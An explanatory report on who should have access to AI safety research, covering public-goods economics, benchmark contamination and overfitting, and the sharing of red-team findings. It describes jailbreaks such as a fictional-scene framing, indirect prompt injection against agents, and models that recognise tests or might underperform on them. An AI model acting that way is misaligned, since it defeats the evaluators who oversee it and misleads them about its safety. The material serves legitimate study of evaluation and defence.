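# Who gets to use AI safety research: open publication, pooling among labs, and the value of evaluation results

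## What is being shared, and who can be let in?

AI safety research is the study of how AI systems fail or cause harm, and how to prevent it. The companies that build large AI models do some of this work, and government institutes, universities, non-profits and independent researchers do the rest. Much of what they produce is practical knowledge about particular models, and whoever produces it has to decide who else may use it. A company can keep a discovery to itself, trade it with another company, share it confidentially with a government institute or publish it online. The choice affects how much the knowledge is worth, whether anyone has a reason to produce more, and what outsiders can learn about the systems they use.

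### Three kinds of safety research

A red-team finding is a record of how someone made a model fail or misbehave in a deliberate test. Suppose a tester asks a chatbot for instructions to make a toxin, and the chatbot refuses. She then asks for a scene in a novel where a chemist explains the process to an apprentice, and the chatbot gives the instructions. The finding consists of the wording of her request, the chatbot's answer and a note on how often the trick works.

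A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test items, with a scoring rule, that measures a dangerous ability or an unsafe behaviour. For example, a benchmark might consist of a thousand multiple-choice questions about handling dangerous viruses, scored by the share of correct answers. A model that gets 90% right is presumably more useful to someone planning an attack than one that gets 30%.

An interpretability result is a finding, tool or dataset about what goes on inside a model. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. For example, a researcher might find a pattern in the numbers that appears whenever the model is about to refuse a request, and then show that suppressing the pattern stops the refusals.

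In all of these cases, people can release the material (prompts, test items, tools) without the result (the score or conclusion), or the result without the material. The owner of the virus questionnaire can publish every model's score and keep the questions private. A company can run a public benchmark on an unreleased model and keep the score secret. A red team can announce that it broke a model within an hour without publishing any of its prompts. Material and result are harder to separate in interpretability, where a precise enough conclusion ("this pattern drives refusal") may give a competent reader most of what she needs to repeat the work. Still, whether a benchmark should be public is usually two questions, one about the items and one about the evaluation results, and the answers can differ.

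### Access regimes, from private to public

An access regime is the set of rules for who may see and use a piece of safety research, and on what conditions. The table lists these regimes from most closed to most open, with the novel-scene trick as the running example.

| Access regime | Who can use the research | What happens to the novel-scene trick |
|---|---|---|
| Private | The organisation that produced it | The company fixes its own model and tells nobody |
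| Exchanged | Two organisations, by agreement | Two companies test each other's models and swap what they find |
| Pooled | Members of a group, who contribute findings and draw on those of the others | The company posts the prompt where only member companies can read it |
| Lodged with a trusted intermediary | A government institute, auditor or non-profit, which reports on it to others | An institute receives the prompt, checks the fix and publishes a verdict |
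| Open under conditions | Anyone who meets the stated conditions | Vetted researchers may query a database of such prompts but not copy it |
| Public | Anyone | The company prints the prompt in a paper |

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, is an example of a pool. Conditional openness often takes the form of structured access, which lets people use a model or dataset under controls without receiving a copy.

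The order is rough, and it follows how far the benefit can reach rather than how many people see the raw material. A pool of eight companies shows the prompt to more people than a single government institute does, but the institute can tell the public something, and the pool doesn't have to. A regime can also change on a timetable. Under coordinated disclosure, a researcher first tells the people who can fix a flaw, then publishes after a set period.

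The trusted intermediary is probably the least familiar arrangement in the table, but a proposal for managing AI training data helps show how one might work. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) proposed a national public trust to hold the text and images on which companies train their models. A board of trustees would manage the data on the public's behalf and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue, and it could require audits as a condition. They argued that controlling access to all the data would give the trust bargaining power that a single writer effectively lacks, because withholding a few data points makes no noticeable difference to a model. Companies already own many safety findings, however, so an intermediary for those would need some other way to obtain them.

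### Rivalry, excludability and the four classes of goods

In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson defined a "collective consumption good" as one where each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption of that good" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Public Goods*). Such goods are now called non-rival. Rice is rival, because Sally cannot eat a grain that Bob has eaten. A symphony is non-rival, because Bob can listen to Bruckner without taking anything from Sally. A few years later Richard Musgrave proposed a different test, excludability, which is whether anyone can keep people from using the good. A landowner can exclude people from a field by fencing it. Streetlights are harder to restrict, since a man who pays for one cannot stop his neighbour from walking home by it.

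For some time economists treated these two properties as a single scale. Hess and Ostrom (2007), in the introduction to a book on knowledge as a shared resource, credit Vincent and Elinor Ostrom with crossing them in 1977 to get four classes. The examples below are theirs.

| | Easy to exclude people | Hard to exclude people |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private goods: doughnuts, personal computers | Common-pool resources: irrigation systems, libraries |
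| **Non-rival** | Club goods: journal subscriptions, day-care centres | Public goods: useful knowledge, sunsets |

James Buchanan introduced club goods into economics in 1965. Marciano (2021), in *James Buchanan*, explains that members of a club share the cost of something non-rival and exclude everyone else. A pool of safety findings closely fits this description. Buchanan cared about clubs because he only partly agreed with Samuelson, who expected people to understate their interest in a collective good so that others would pay for it, and concluded that only government could supply enough. Buchanan thought this was true of large groups, where each person takes everyone else's behaviour as given. In a small group, people can see that their own conduct affects what the others do, and they sometimes cooperate without compulsion. By that argument, a handful of AI companies might sustain a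 pool that thousands could not, though the argument gives them no reason to admit anyone else.

Clubs also have a best size. Each new member of a swimming club lowers the bill for the others, but past some point also gets in their way. When labs pool confidential findings, the equivalent of crowding would presumably be the risk of leaks, which grows with each additional reader.

A good can change category. Marciano lists libraries among the club goods, while Hess and Ostrom put them with the common-pool resources, and both are reasonable, because the answer depends on whether a library restricts entry and how crowded it gets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of radio, which was a public good while nobody could easily stop a listener from tuning in, but is no longer one in the digital age. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and the police pursue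 thieves. Excludability therefore depends largely on technology, law and custom. A company's red-team finding is excludable while the company guards it, and stops being so when an employee discloses it or an outsider discovers the same trick. Making a finding excludable again is much harder, because nobody can withdraw a prompt that thousands of people have copied. This gives a cautious holder some reason to wait before publishing.

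Different parts of the same research can also be different kinds of goods. In Hess and Ostrom's example, Einstein's theory of relativity is non-rival, but a printed book that explains it is a private good. Similarly, a method for finding flaws in models is non-rival, but the engineers and computers that apply it are not. A company that gives the method to a competitor still has it, but may have to spare an engineer for a week to explain it.

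Hess and Ostrom also distinguish a common-pool resource, which is a type of good, from common property, which is a legal arrangement that people choose. Garrett Hardin conflated the two in his 1968 essay on the "tragedy of the commons", where herdsmen ruin a shared pasture by each adding more cattle. His pasture was open to anyone, whereas Hess and Ostrom point to many groups that have managed shared water, forests and fisheries well under their own rules. For safety research, the equivalent distinction is between how use affects the research, which its owner cannot simply decide, and the access rules, which the owner chooses. When the two are mismatched, open access to a rival resource invites overuse, or restrictions on a non-rival one prevent uses that would have taken nothing from anyone. The legal scholar Michael Heller calls a version of the second problem the "anticommons", in which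 excessive property rights leave scientific resources underused.

### When use depletes a resource

For most kinds of knowledge, it is more useful to ask how quickly the value changes as more users gain access than to classify the knowledge as either rival or non-rival. Let b(n) be the value of a resource to each user when n users have it.

- If b falls as n rises, use depletes the resource.
- If b stays constant, the resource is non-rival.
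- If b rises with n, use enhances the resource, and it is anti-rival.

The political scientist Steven Weber coined "anti-rival" in *The Success of Open Source* (2004), a book about software that anyone may copy and alter, to describe goods that become more valuable as more people use them. A new user of such software may report a fault or write an improvement, which gives every earlier user a better program. Languages are the other stock example, since English is worth more to each speaker the more people speak it. The software case depends on users giving something back, because someone who only downloads the program does not make it more valuable to anyone else.

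The total value of the resource is n × b(n), and it need not move in the same direction as b. When one more user joins n existing ones, the total changes by

b(n+1) − n × [b(n) − b(n+1)]

The first term is what the newcomer gains, and the second is what the existing users lose between them. Total value rises as long as the gain exceeds the loss, even though each existing user is worse off. Suppose a test is worth 100 to a sole user, 40 to each of ten users, and 3 to each of a hundred. The value to each user falls as more are let in, but the total rises from 100 to 400 with ten users, then drops to 300 with a hundred. With ten users, the test is worth only 40 to its original owner, who would want something in return for sharing it.

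Fisheries are the classic example of a resource that loses value this way. In the 1950s, H. Scott Gordon and Anthony Scott showed that boats with no limit on their catch will take more than either the maximum sustainable yield or the most profitable one (summarised in Hess and Ostrom, 2003, *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*). Each skipper counts the first term of the formula, his own catch, and ignores the second, the effect on the other boats.

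Two simplifications in b(n) matter for safety research. First, it depends on how many users there are but not on what they do. One careless user who pastes a benchmark's questions onto a website could do more damage than a hundred careful ones if the questions end up in the training data of later models (contamination). Second, it is an average over people who may want opposite things. Someone who plans to misuse a model is also a "user" of a red-team finding, and his gain is a loss to everybody else, so a sensible total would have to subtract it.

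Wear through use is different from obsolescence, where a resource loses value because models have improved. A test that every new model passes with full marks no longer distinguishes between them, even if its questions have stayed secret. In the notation above, wear is a fall in b as n grows at a given date, and obsolescence is a fall in b over time with n held fixed. Secrecy can slow wear but not obsolescence. If a resource will be obsolete in a year anyway, guarding it until then preserves little of its value and denies it to everyone who could have used it. Distinguishing wear from obsolescence in practice requires a comparison, ideally between a widely used resource and a secret one of the same age and difficulty.

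### The claim that AI safety is a public good

Several international statements describe AI safety as a global public good. The phrase is appealing partly because it comes with an explanation of why there is too little AI safety. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a two-person example that also applies to companies. Suppose a safety tool would be worth 100 to each of two companies and costs 150 to build, and neither can keep the other from using it. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If only one pays, it loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each is better off not paying, whatever the other does, so nobody builds the tool and both forgo the 25. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, describes the same problem in the real industry, where a company that takes safety measures bears the cost but cannot capture all of the benefit.

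People who use the phrase apply it to different goods. In September 2024, the Venice statement of the International Dialogues on AI Safety applied it to safety protocols and verification methods, and the Manhattan Declaration applied it to scientific understanding of AI. A UN advisory body added institutional capacity and the infrastructure for developing AI.

The claim is most plausible for the outcome, a world in which AI systems do not cause catastrophes. Like a stable climate, that would benefit everyone, and nobody could be excluded from it. Blomquist and colleagues acknowledge that the tools for achieving it "may themselves be excludable or rivalrous". For example, a company can keep secret a prompt that breaks a model. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, which gives companies and governments a motive not to share them.

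Blomquist and colleagues argue that safety knowledge gets out in the end because the field has a custom of posting papers and code openly. That conclusion seems hasty, since a custom can change, and a finding that takes three years to spread may arrive after the models it concerns have gone out of use. They also list claims such as "standards improve with wider adoption" and "safety knowledge grows with use" under non-rivalry, but these describe anti-rival goods, which is a much stronger claim. Hess and Ostrom's remark that "the more people who share useful knowledge, the greater the common good" is safer, since n × b(n) rises with n even when b is flat. Whether b itself rises, holds steady or falls has to be checked case by case, and the answer could easily differ for the virus questionnaire, the novel-scene prompt and the refusal pattern.

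## Do safety benchmarks wear out when many people use them?

A benchmark score is an estimate of how a model would do on questions beyond those in the benchmark. The thousand questions in the virus questionnaire are a sample of everything a person planning an attack might ask, and a model that gets 90% of them right would probably get about 90% of the others right too. That inference holds only while the model is independent of the sample. Once the questions have influenced the model, or the choice of which model to report, the score may be a poor estimate of how the model would do on other questions.

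A benchmark can wear out in several ways, and not all of them depend on how many people use it. Most of the evidence comes from tests of capabilities, such as recognising images, doing arithmetic or fixing software, so conclusions about safety benchmarks rest partly on analogy.

### How a test loses value

Contamination is the most direct way a benchmark wears out. A model trained on the test's questions and answers can answer correctly without having the ability the test is meant to measure. This can happen without cheating, because developers collect training text from the internet in bulk and may fail to filter the test out.

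A developer can also wear out a test without seeing the answers. Suppose a lab changes its training recipe, scores the new model, keeps the change if the score went up, and repeats this two hundred times. Some of the changes it keeps are real improvements, but others just happen to suit the test's questions. The build-up of these lucky changes is called adaptive overfitting. It is "adaptive" because each trial depends on the results of earlier ones.

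Selective submission takes even less effort. A lab submits ten nearly identical models and publishes only the highest score. None of the models has learned anything from the test, but the published score includes any gain from chance.

A developer may also train a model for the test, using material that resembles it in format and subject but contains none of its items. This is hard to object to in principle, since models improve at anything through practice. It becomes a problem when a reader takes a higher score as evidence of something broader than skill at that kind of question.

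Finally, a model may recognise that it is taking a test. This matters most for safety, because many safety benchmarks measure what a model does rather than what it can do. A model that refuses dangerous requests only when they look like items from a known benchmark would score well without being safe in ordinary use, even if it had memorised no answers. Publishing a test gives later models its exact wording to match, but they might also recognise a secret test written in an artificial style. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) quotes a fragment of reasoning from its model GPT-5.2 that includes the remark "Hidden tests will check new behavior". The remark is evidently about how the model's work would be graded, but the fragment doesn't show that the model would otherwise have written different code.

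### The statistics of reuse

Even a new test has sampling error. If a model would get half of all possible questions right, its score on 1,000 of them will typically be a percentage point or two off 50%. The question is how much the error in scores grows as people keep testing models on the same questions.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper about machine-learning competitions, begin with the easy case, in which someone fixes all k models before seeing any scores. For a single model and n test items, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of the score missing the truth by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of k scores misses by that much is at most k times larger:

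2k × exp(−2ε²n)

Because ε is in the exponent, a small increase in ε offsets a very large increase in k. On a 1,000-item test, the 95% margin of error is 4.3 percentage points for one model, 6.4 for a hundred models at once and 8.0 for ten thousand. The worst error grows only like √(log k/n), so a test can stay accurate through many evaluations of this kind.

The argument no longer holds when a submission can depend on earlier scores, as Blum and Hardt show with an attack on a yes/no test of n questions. An attacker who knows nothing about the subject submits k randomly filled answer sheets, keeps those that score at least 50%, and makes a final sheet from their majority answer to each question. The sheets she keeps did well by luck, but they agree with the answer key slightly more often than not, by an edge of roughly 1/√n on each question. A majority vote over many sheets magnifies this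 edge by about √k, so the final sheet beats 50% by something like √(k/n), even though she would still score 50% on fresh questions.

The table gives these worst-case errors for a 1,000-item test, calculated with natural logarithms and all constants set to one. An error of 0.32 means 32 percentage points. The last column gives the errors for the Ladder, a remedy explained below.

| Submissions (k) | All fixed in advance: √(log k/n) | Free to depend on earlier scores: √(k/n) | Same, with the Ladder: (log k/n)^(1/3) |
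|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | above 1 | 0.21 |

Since scores run from 0 to 1, an error of 1 means that the test guarantees nothing. The constants matter, however. By a rough calculation, the majority-vote attack on a 1,000-item test would raise a random guesser's score from 50% to about 57% after 100 submissions and 71% after 1,000. Picking the best of the random answer sheets would give about 54% and 55%. So the table exaggerates the difference at 100 submissions, but the gap widens quickly as submissions increase.

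An honest analyst can end up in the same position. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes. The labels were random, so no method could truly beat 50% accuracy. The simulated analyst looked for attributes that correlated with the label in the training data, kept those whose correlation also showed up in the held-out data, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out data. Checking each attribute against held-out data was a careful step, but because she used the results to choose attributes, the same data could no longer give a fair measure of the classifier's accuracy.

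Both papers propose to fix this by giving the analyst less feedback. The Ladder publishes a new score only if it beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Random sheets rarely clear the margin, so the attacker learns little from them. Hardt later found a randomised version with a smaller error (*Climbing a shaky ladder*, 2017). Thresholdout, the method of Dwork and colleagues, compares performance on the training data with performance on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst learns only that they are close. If they differ, she gets the held-out figure with random noise added, which uses up part of a fixed budget.

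More users make the problem harder even under the Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. That result concerns one participant with many accounts, so it would apply to ten labs only if they shared what they learned from their scores. To the extent that they do, through papers or staff who change jobs, a benchmark would need about ten times as many questions for ten labs as for one to give the same guarantee. In the notation of the previous section, this is a reason to expect b(n) to fall as n rises, though only in the worst case.

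### Heavy use without much wear

Real users are not usually trying to defeat the test. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had used intensively for years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could, then ran existing models on the new images. Accuracy dropped significantly, but the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of improvement on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. Later models therefore dropped less than earlier ones. If reuse had caused the drop, later models should have dropped more, because their designers had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test. Accuracy probably fell because the new images were a little harder.

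The same year, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked at 120 competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the contest, and the private part decides the winner. A large gap between the two scores would suggest overfitting to the public part. In one contest, people made 35,247 submissions against 249,344 public items, for which √(k/n) is 0.38, yet the public and private scores nearly matched. Another contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public items, so the formula places no limit on the error. The top submissions' public and private scores still differed by only about one percentage point, and the private scores tended to be better.

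Roelofs and colleagues found exceptions among the contests scored by accuracy. One had a public test set of 90 items, another drew all its data from seven people, and in a third the organisers had not split the data randomly. In the other contests, the effects were typically below one percentage point.

Blum and Hardt had already suggested why. If people use the test only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best, they are in effect applying the Ladder's rule themselves. Repeated tuning therefore seems to be a minor cause of wear when the test is large and the users are trying to build something that works.

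But Kaggle contestants never see the answers to the test items. Anyone can download a typical language-model benchmark with its answers, and so can the software that collects training data. The Kaggle results are therefore weak evidence about whether such benchmarks wear out.

### A replication of a public maths test

The fairest check on contamination would compare a widely used test with a secret one of the same difficulty. Zhang, Da and colleagues at Scale AI, a data company, came close to this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They chose GSM8k, a public set of school maths problems that OpenAI released in 2021, and had people write 1,205 new problems in the same style without help from any language model. They called the new set GSM1k.

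Much of the work went into showing that the two sets were alike. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, against 20% by chance. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was if anything slightly easier. If a model scored lower on the new set, harder questions were therefore unlikely to be the reason.

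Scores fell by up to 8% on the new problems. Almost every Phi and Mistral model did worse on them, while the most capable models of the time dropped little or not at all. Zhang and colleagues also measured how readily each model would generate the text of the GSM8k problems, and the models that did so more readily tended to drop further. The relationship was moderate (r² = 0.36), so memorisation explains only part of the gap.

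The best models may have held up because their developers filtered the training data more carefully, or because they were good enough at arithmetic that a few memorised answers made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop, and it would be odd for a company to clean the data for just one of its models. If they are right, a strong model's score can be accurate even on a contaminated test, at least when the test is easy for it. On a hard test, contamination can still inflate the score, since the model may only be able to get some questions right by memorising the answers.

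Even the models with large drops had done more than memorize the answers. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems. Contamination at this level inflates scores but leaves them meaningful, and it distorts a comparison between two close competitors more than a judgement of whether a model can do arithmetic at all. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt argues more broadly that anyone who accepts that AI has progressed must also accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked, because the field advanced by competing on them.

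### Many submissions, one published score

Chatbot Arena is a public website where a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings. The prompts change constantly, so there is no fixed set of questions to memorise, which might help the test hold up well.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the Arena's organisers let a few companies test many models privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 private variants on the site in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. To test whether this practice could raise a company's ranking without any improvement in its models, they submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069. The margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped, so the difference was ordinary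 noise. But four other models ranked between the two copies, so a company could gain four places by publishing only the higher-rated one.

The effect grows with more copies. A margin of 20 points implies a standard error of about 10, so the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 20 points above its true rating. Choosing among variants that differ can raise the score more. Singh and colleagues tried two versions of a larger model and got 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. Their simulations suggest still bigger gains, but the figures are inconsistent (about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another), so it seems safer to rely on the live experiments.

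Companies also get training data from the site, and those whose models appear more often collect more of the visitors' prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data. Singh and colleagues also trained models with different amounts of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a separate test whose results closely track the Arena's. Raising the Arena's share of the training data from zero to 70% lifted the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Replacing the prompts every day does not prevent this kind of training towards the test if the new prompts resemble the old ones.

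Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and felt that the Arena had shown its models too seldom. They disclose this, and the experiment with identical models doesn't depend on anyone's motives. The Arena case shows that the harm from use can depend more on the terms of access than on the number of users. Publishing every score from the twenty-seven submissions would have given readers some information about the noise.

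### Contamination and broken questions in SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks. In each, a model gets a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and has to write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released this version in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an earlier set and removed those with obvious flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, for two reasons that are easy to confuse.

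One was that many of the remaining tasks were faulty. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not reliably solve in 64 attempts, and had at least six software engineers examine each. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, which is 16% of the benchmark. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the bug report didn't call for. For example, one test tries to load a function named "get_annotation", so a model fails if it solves the problem but gives the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests check for features that the description leaves out.

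The other reason was contamination. OpenAI gave GPT-5 fifteen turns per task to try to get memorised details from three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. This shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

Faulty items lower scores and contamination raises them, so the two can partly cancel out. Contamination can also help a model pass faulty items. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that is not explicitly requested in the bug report, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the software's release notes. If the other tasks are sound, a model without such knowledge should score no higher than about 84%. The best published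 score had reached 80.9%, so any further gains would have come largely from recalling information seen in training.

Only the contamination could count as wear, since the faults were there from the start. It is unclear how much the benchmark's popularity contributed to the contamination. The bug reports and their fixes were online before the benchmark existed, so a developer that trained on public code would have picked them up even if the benchmark had had only one user. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

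OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The company's earlier probe had found some contamination there too, but the cases were rarer and milder, and no model could recite a complete fix. Over eight months, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. AI agents supervised by humans had identified 200 broken tasks, and engineers working separately had identified 249.

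That audit looked only at faulty items, so it is not evidence that SWE-bench Pro had worn out. The faults also don't all push scores in the same direction. Overly strict tests reject good work, while tests that check too little let unfinished work pass. With 30% of the tasks broken, a model that passes 80.3% of the set must be passing at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lax tests, good guesses or memory.

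### Evidence on safety benchmarks

There is little evidence on whether safety benchmarks wear out with use. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that one filter for harmful requests scored 91.0% on 1,300 published prompts but 33.8% on 145 new ones. However, the published prompts made their requests openly, while the new ones disguised them, much like the novel-scene trick. The filter may have overfitted to public prompts, or the new prompts may have been harder. Finding out which would take new prompts matched to the published ones in style and difficulty, as GSM1k was matched to GSM8K.

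Some safety datasets are used both to train models and to check their safety. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes one such dataset, AnswerCarefully, which has 1,800 questions in Japanese with reference answers. Training on these answers is sensible, but a model that has done so will presumably do better on these questions than on other sensitive ones.

The consequences of wear also depend on what a safety benchmark measures. If the virus questionnaire leaks into the training data, a model's score goes up and it looks more dangerous than it is. This error is on the side of caution, and the developer has every reason to notice it and filter the questions out. If a benchmark instead measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, training on those requests makes the model look safer, and the developer gains from the error. The model really does refuse those requests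 afterwards, but its refusal rate is no longer informative about requests outside the benchmark. Refusal tests therefore probably need more protection from contamination than ability tests do. Recognition could produce false reassurance on either kind of test, because a model that recognised an ability test might also underperform on it.

### Remedies and their price

The easiest precaution is a marker string, often called a canary. The author puts this unique sequence of characters in every file of the benchmark so that developers can search their training data for it and delete whatever contains it. OpenAI recommends strict use of canaries, along with password protection for posted files. Markers depend on every developer filtering for them. They also fail when someone copies a question without the marker, and they could not have protected SWE-bench Verified, whose source material was already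 public.

A held-out test set gives stronger protection but takes more work to build. Scale AI's annotators wrote 2,108 school arithmetic problems to get the 1,205 usable ones in GSM1k, and questions about viruses would require scarcer experts. OpenAI calls privately authored tests resource-intensive, though increasingly necessary. The questions also can't be kept fully secret, because testing a company's closed model means sending the company the questions. Zhang and colleagues had to do this, and could only say that they believed companies typically don't train on such data. As a precaution, they kept a few extra problems out of GSM1k. Withholding the answers helps when they are hard to work out, but a refusal test has no secret answers, so only its prompts can be hidden.

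FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private, shows two other drawbacks of secrecy. In January 2025 it emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to problems in it, which its competitors did not, so a test described as private was still visible to one developer. In June 2026 Epoch published a correction that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Public tests also contain many errors, as both versions of SWE-bench show, but anyone can look for them. When a test is private or classified by a government, outsiders depend on its owner to look. Use therefore improves a benchmark in one respect, because users find errors, and secrecy reduces that benefit.

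AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, applies the held-out approach to safety. It scores how chatbots respond to hazardous requests, using hidden prompts for the official result and separate practice prompts for developers. A developer can still train a model on the practice prompts, and if the hidden ones are similar enough, the model's official score will also rise. That is fine if the model has also become safer on requests unlike either set, but the score alone isn't enough to establish that.

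Another approach is to keep changing the questions. Some maths tests use templates that produce new numbers each time, so no question appears twice. Zhang and colleagues point out that this covers only a tiny portion of the possible problems, since the structure stays the same. In more ambitious designs, people write new questions that the current models get wrong, then train the models and repeat the process. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof by the institute's researchers that progress under such a scheme can stall after a few rounds. Refreshing also makes scores harder to compare over time, because a model that scores higher in September than its predecessor did in March may have faced easier questions. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* lists systematic refreshing of safety benchmarks as a task for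 future work.

Limiting feedback, as the Ladder and Thresholdout do, requires few new questions. But somebody has to run the test and control what participants learn, which is impossible once they can download the test. Limiting feedback also makes the test less useful for research, since a developer who learns only that her model failed to beat its previous best can't see which questions it got wrong.

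Zhang and colleagues tried to offset some of the drawbacks of secrecy by committing in advance to a release date. They promised to publish GSM1k in June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open-source models reached 95% on it, reasoning that the problems would by then be too easy to separate new models. This suits ability tests, because the problems become public at about the time they stop being useful. A release date is harder to choose for a refusal test. The hidden set is still useful after one model refuses 99% of it, because the next might refuse only 60%, and publishing the prompts would make that harder to detect.

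## Do red-team findings lose value when they are shared?

A benchmark becomes less useful when its questions influence the models it is supposed to measure, whereas a red-team finding is meant to influence the model. A developer who learns of the novel-scene trick trains the next version to refuse it. If the training works, the developer has gained most of the finding's benefit, whether or not anyone else has seen the finding.

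Other developers can use a shared red-team finding to fix the same weakness in their own models, and one company's repair doesn't make another's less effective. But attackers can also use the finding against any model that still has the weakness. Which effect is larger depends mainly on how many models have the weakness, how quickly and fully developers can repair it, and whether attackers would have found it anyway.

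### What a finding is worth after the repair

OpenAI has trained a model called GPT-Red to attack its other models, and it trains new releases on those attacks. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026), an early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. On a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it works less than 10% of the time. The finding is now much less useful to an attacker, but it still has some value. At a 5% success rate, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

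OpenAI can also keep using the finding as a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not come back. This is useful because training a model for a new purpose may undo an earlier repair. But passing a regression test is little evidence that a model will resist new attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, but OpenAI had trained it on attacks from the same source, so the figure is open to the same doubt as a refusal score on published prompts.

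Old attack techniques still work on models that nobody has repaired. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (FAR.AI, 2026) describes a test of four leading models, published in July 2026 by a non-profit that studies AI security. The testers collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques for getting past a model's safeguards and combined them into 1,500 attacks per model. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the dangerous requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. They found 448 universal attacks on Grok 4.5, the first at a cost of roughly $58, and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the first at roughly $278. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost of finding one above $14,200. All four developers could have read about the same techniques, so publishing a technique evidently doesn't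 guarantee that developers will protect their models against it.

### Weaknesses that transfer between models

Developers would have little reason to tell one another about their models' faults if each model had different ones. The best evidence that models share faults comes from public contests in which people attack AI agents. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it read email, look up records or buy things.

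In March and April 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a contest to attack AI agents with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the other sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the 44 scenarios the organisers built, each with something the agent was not supposed to do. In one, the agent acted as a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and contestants tried to make it reveal someone else's record. The organisers hid the names of the 22 models and offered $171,800 in prizes. Automated judges scored the attacks, and government experts reviewed difficult appeals.

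Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Contestants broke every model. They did best with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or log file. These attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. After 10 to 100 attacks, most models had broken the rules in nearly all scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini also failed, although neither had been in the contest, so no contestant had tailored an attack to them. One attack, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three Google models and in 33% on one model each from Cohere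 and Meta.

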